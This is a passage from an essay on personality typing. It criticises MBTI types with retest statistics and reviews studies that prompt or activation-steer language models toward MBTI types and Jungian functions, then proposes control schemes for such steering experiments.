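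$$P = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi} \approx .82$$

If the four letters are independent, the probability that all four repeat is $.82^4$, or about 45 per cent. More than half of people would change type, even though most researchers would accept the reliability of each scale.

The changes come mostly from people near the median, where the cut is made. Someone who first scores exactly at the median has a 50 per cent chance of scoring on the other side next time. The chance is 21 per cent at half a standard deviation from the median and 5 per cent at a full standard deviation. About 38 per cent of people are within half a standard deviation of the median.

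Suppose instead that people really came in two kinds on each scale, that everyone of one kind had the same true score, and that error alone brought the retest correlation down to .85. The two groups would hardly overlap. Each letter would repeat about 98 per cent of the time and the whole type about 93 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for continuous scores with the same reliability.

### The publisher's reply

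The Myers-Briggs Company objects that the 50 per cent figure comes from a 1979 study of a version it replaced in 1998. In research on the replacement, 65 per cent of people kept all four letters over four weeks, and 93 per cent kept at least three. Retest correlations over one month ranged from .94 to .97.

The objection to the old figure is fair, but the new figures are close to what continuous scores would produce. With a retest correlation of .95, the formula predicts that 65 per cent of people would keep all four letters and 95 per cent would keep at least three. If the types were real and uniform, nearly everyone would keep all four.

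| Retest correlation | One letter repeats | All four repeat |
|---|---|---|
| .57 | 69% | 23% |
| .81 | 80% | 41% |
| .86 | 83% | 47% |
| .95 | 90% | 65% |

The lower rows of correlations matter too. The company reports values from .57 to .81 over periods of up to four years. For the latest version, the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* gives .81 to .86 among 1,721 adults who took it twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart. If those scores are roughly normal, between 41 and 47 per cent of people would keep their type, which is close to the figure the company calls outdated. (The estimates would be somewhat higher if the cuts were far from the median or the scales were correlated.)

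The Myers & Briggs Foundation also cites a 2002 meta-analysis by Capraro that found reliability generally between .80 and .87, but as low as .64 for thinking and feeling. According to the foundation, a newer synthesis of 193 studies by Erford and colleagues found internal consistency between .845 and .921. These are good figures for the scales, but they aren't evidence for the types, because items can be highly consistent whether or not the scores fall into two groups. Of the 193 studies, 178 reported how many people had each type. None of the 193 examined the structure of the scores or retested people, although the foundation says the synthesis missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.

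The foundation's more general answer is that critics are applying the wrong standard, because type tests sort people into groups instead of measuring them as trait tests do. But a test that sorts people should still put the same person in the same group each time. Handedness meets this standard, since most people strongly favour one hand for writing and very few would name a different hand if asked again next month.

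The Myers-Briggs Company also argues that, since its scales correlate with the Big Five, anyone who thinks the scales measure nothing must say the same of the Big Five. This is a good defence of the scales, but it is also a reason to report scores instead of type letters, because the correlations are with continuous traits. Splitting a normally distributed score at the median lowers its retest correlation from .85 to .65 and puts a person just above the median in the same category as someone at the top of the scale.

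### Types that come from data

Jung and Myers started from a theory, so their failure leaves open whether better types exist. Gerlach and colleagues (2018) looked for them in the Big Five scores of more than 1.5 million people, from four data sets. Their model described the scores as a mixture of overlapping clouds. By the usual criteria, the model fitted best with 13 clouds, but it can take several clouds to fit a skewed distribution that contains no groups. To find out which clouds were meaningful, the researchers shuffled each trait's scores among people. Only four clouds were clearly denser in the real data than in the shuffled data. They called these types average, reserved, self-centred and role model.

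Freudenstein and colleagues (2019) replied that the four types may be neither robust nor exhaustive. Even if they are robust, a region of trait scores with more people in it than expected isn't a category with a boundary. Many people may still fall between such regions, and their trait scores would describe them better than a list of types would.

Taxometric methods test for categories more directly. One of them uses three indicators of a trait. The researcher sorts people by the first indicator, divides them into narrow slices and calculates how strongly the other two are related within each slice. If there are two categories, the relationship is strongest in the slice with an even mixture of both, because one indicator then helps to identify a person's category and so predict the other. If the trait is continuous, the relationship is about equally strong in every slice. Haslam and colleagues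 (2020) reviewed 317 findings from studies of personality and mental disorder that had compared their data with simulated categorical and continuous data. Findings that favoured continuous dimensions outnumbered those that favoured categories by about five to one.

### Giving models a type

In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o mini to respond as each of the 16 MBTI types and gave it a 60-item type questionnaire. The scores separated clearly on three of the four scales and less clearly on the sensing–intuition scale. But the prompt for each item included four examples of the answers the intended type would give, so the result is mainly evidence that the model can follow examples. Besta and colleagues also recommend treating the four scales as continuous.

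Without an assigned type, models hardly differ. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, each in its original form and in three compressed forms that store the parameters with less precision. Of the 24 versions, 19 came out as ENFJ and the other five as ENTJ, so only two of the 16 possible types appeared. Fu and colleagues suggest that this reflects the helpful assistant character that training produces, but it could also reflect a preference for attractive answers.

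A model's type can also change with the questionnaire. AI Psychometrics Lab, a website that reports models' test results, found mostly INTJs when it used a type questionnaire. When it worked out types from Big Five scores, for a smaller set of models, they were more often ENFJ. The two types share two of their four letters, the same number that two types picked at random would share on average.

### Steering Jungian functions

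*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* looks for directions in the activations. It uses a scheme from later followers of Jung that has eight "functions": thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form. Extraverted feeling, for example, includes attending to the mood of a room, and introverted feeling includes being true to private values. The study scores each function separately instead of sorting models into types.

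A 70-billion-parameter Llama model first wrote self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, based partly on people's ratings of them. Three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, then played the characters and answered a questionnaire about the functions. For each function, the study took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters, had them answer five open-ended questions, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. It then added the resulting vectors to the models' activations, with no character in the prompt, and gave the models the questionnaire again.

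The scores moved for all eight functions in all three models. These are the results for some of them, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and function | No steering | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraverted feeling | 81.6 | 39.7 | 92.4 |
| Llama, introverted sensing | 74.7 | 33.7 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, extraverted intuition | 81.4 | 36.0 | 86.0 |
| Gemma, introverted intuition | 64.1 | 56.4 | 70.9 |
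| Qwen, introverted feeling | 73.2 | 65.2 | 74.9 |

The ranges are about 50 points for the first three rows and about 10 for the last. Most of the movement is downward, and no score rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level. The paper attributes this to the high starting scores, but that can't be the whole reason, because none of the three scores that started below 70, including Gemma's introverted intuition, rose by more than 7 points.

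The large drops are less impressive than they look. With $\bar{P}$ for the average answer to forward-keyed items and $\bar{N}$ for the average answer to reverse-keyed ones, the study calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{4}\left(0.7\,\bar{P} + 0.3\,(6 - \bar{N}) - 1\right)$$

A model that answers 3 to every item, or answers at random, scores 50 on every function. A model that answers 1 to every item scores 30. In 19 of the 24 combinations of model and function, the lowest score stayed above 50, so a vector that only made the answers more random or neutral could have produced that score. The other five lowest scores fell between 33 and 48, which could be explained by the model disagreeing with more of the items. The study discarded settings in which the model failed to complete the questionnaire more than a fifth of the time, but a completed questionnaire can still contain meaningless answers.

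Some results do favour a more specific effect. In nearly every case, adding the vector gave the highest score and subtracting it gave the lowest, whereas simply disturbing the model would lower high scores whether the vector was added or subtracted. The question would be easier to settle with separate averages for the two kinds of item, results for random vectors of the same size, and a table of each vector's effect on the other seven functions.

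The items also differ in how attractive they sound. For extraverted feeling, a forward-keyed item is about making sure everyone in a group feels included, while a reverse-keyed one is about becoming "coldly critical" under stress. Unsteered Llama scored at least 74 on all eight functions, both introverted and extraverted, which suggests it was mostly choosing the flattering answers. A vector that weakened this preference would lower the score for the function it was named after without affecting the function itself.

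The study also tested whether a vector for two functions together resembles a combination of their separate vectors. On Llama, the remainder left by the best combination averaged .38 of the joint vector's length, compared with .77 for vectors built from unrelated pairs of functions. But the joint vector came from the characters with the highest and lowest sums of the two scores, and many of these characters probably also had extreme scores on one of the functions. We would therefore expect some resemblance for any two scores, whether or not they measured Jungian functions.

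When the study plotted the eight vectors in two dimensions, the two thinking vectors lay close together, as did the two feeling vectors. The introverted and extraverted intuition vectors lay opposite each other, as did the two sensing vectors. This matches Jung's distinction between functions for judging and functions for perceiving. The plot is weak evidence for Jung's theory, though, because eight points can form many patterns that someone could match to a theory afterwards, and the questionnaire was written with the theory in mind.

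The paper treats the functions only as convenient labels for behaviour and states that its results "should not be read as evidence for Jungian theory". No people rated the steered models' answers, so the study doesn't show whether a model that reports more extraverted feeling would seem warmer to people.

### What a passed test is worth

That warning applies to the Big Five as well. How much a passed test should raise our confidence in a construct depends on how often a bad construct would pass too:

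$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{empty} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{empty})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{empty})}$$

Suppose 95 per cent of real traits and 90 per cent of empty ones have a vector that moves their questionnaire score. Finding such a vector then multiplies the odds that a trait is real by only 1.06. If just 10 per cent of empty traits had one, finding it would multiply the odds by 9.5. Hardly anyone has measured the rate for empty traits, so we don't know which figure is closer to the truth.

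The Jungian study can't be used to estimate that rate, because its scheme isn't empty. If the MBTI's scales overlap with the Big Five, the Jungian functions may well overlap with them too, and a vector for extraverted feeling might work because it changes something like agreeableness. The study does show that researchers can steer scores for a scheme whose validity in people is in doubt, so steering a score can't by itself establish the construct the score is named after.

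### Could types suit models better than people?

A defender of types could reply that the human evidence is irrelevant to models. Zierahn and colleagues found that the Big Five don't separate in models, so a scheme that works in people can fail in models, and the reverse might also be true. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories*, also caution against assuming that a model's answers reproduce how human traits go together. Models might even be better candidates for types than people are, because a model can switch characters in a single sentence and the internet contains many descriptions of what an INTJ is like.

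This is a reasonable argument for testing types in models, and assessors can use the same tests as they would for people. An assessor could collect a model's scores under several hundred prompts and check whether they leave a gap in the middle. If the scores correlate .85 between two wordings and a letter repeats about 82 per cent of the time, continuous scores are enough to explain the result. If the letter repeats 98 per cent of the time instead, categories are much more plausible. The assessor could then check whether the type predicts behaviour that the four scores don't.

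Type names may also be useful in prompts. Besta and colleagues report that models prompted as "feeling" types wrote more emotionally expressive stories. A developer who wants such stories can use the label without believing the theory behind it, just as a director can ask an actor to play a typical Scorpio without believing in astrology.

### Using empty schemes as controls

Astrology is a natural control because it describes personality in detail and has no scientific support. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy (2026) had GPT-4 write one questionnaire from a psychiatric manual and another from an astrology textbook, then gave both to 600 people along with a Big Five questionnaire. Monsa told The Jerusalem Post that astrology served as "a negative control".

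The astrology questionnaire failed some tests and passed others. Its items had weaker internal consistency, and according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, they didn't group by the four elements (fire, earth, air and water) as intended. They formed broader patterns that resembled established personality dimensions. But GPT-4 predicted people's average answers better for the astrology items (a correlation of .85) than for the psychiatric ones (.71). The astrology questionnaire also predicted many life outcomes about as well as the other questionnaires did, though it did worse on mental health.

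The likely reason is that the items described real differences between people. Agreeing with "I enjoy being the centre of attention" is evidence of extraversion, even if the item came from a description of Leo. Astrology is wrong about which tendencies belong together and why. A control for a steering study therefore has to separate the items' content from how the scheme groups them, and one empty scheme isn't enough for that.

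| Control scheme | How to build it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Deal the real questionnaire's items at random into new "traits", with the same number of reverse-keyed items in each | The items can be steered however they are grouped |
| Astrological | Use standard descriptions of the zodiac signs | The model and the judge know the same stereotype |
| Invented | Put unrelated tendencies under a made-up name | The model can act out any definition |

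An invented trait called "veltic" might consist of writing short sentences, preferring even numbers and distrusting maps. TechRadar reports that GPT-4 produced personality-style items from an oven manual, and that manual could supply other invented traits.

Each control should go through the same procedure as the real scheme, with as many layers and steering strengths to choose from. Otherwise the real vectors may do better only because the researchers tried more settings for them. The people or models that judge the answers shouldn't know which schemes are real. With 19 shuffled versions, a real scheme that was no better than them would come first only one time in 20.

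A vector built from short sentences, even numbers and distrust of maps will probably produce all three, so moving the score won't distinguish the schemes. Building each vector from half of a trait's tendencies and measuring the other half is more informative. If extraversion is a trait in a model, a vector built from talkativeness and energy should also make that model seek company. But there is no reason to expect a vector built from short sentences and even numbers to affect the model's opinion of maps.

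Suppose a vector for extraversion raises scores by 20 points on the half of the items used to build it and by 14 on the half left out. Vectors for shuffled traits raise scores by an average of 20 and 4 points. The transfer is then 70 per cent for extraversion and 20 per cent for the shuffled traits. Some of that 20 per cent may come from a general push towards attractive answers, which the shuffled items share. The difference of 50 percentage points is evidence that the tendencies in extraversion go together in the model.

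This transfer could still come from what people write about extraverts in the model's training data. The zodiac can help test that explanation, because the training data also contains many descriptions of Leos as confident, generous and dramatic. If a vector built from Leo's supposed confidence and generosity also makes the model dramatic, as reliably as the extraversion vector makes it seek company, then exposure to a common description is enough to produce the transfer.

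The MBTI's scales would probably beat the shuffled controls, because they overlap with the Big Five. That would support the scales, but the 16 types would need a separate test of whether a model's four-letter type predicts anything about it that its four scores don't.
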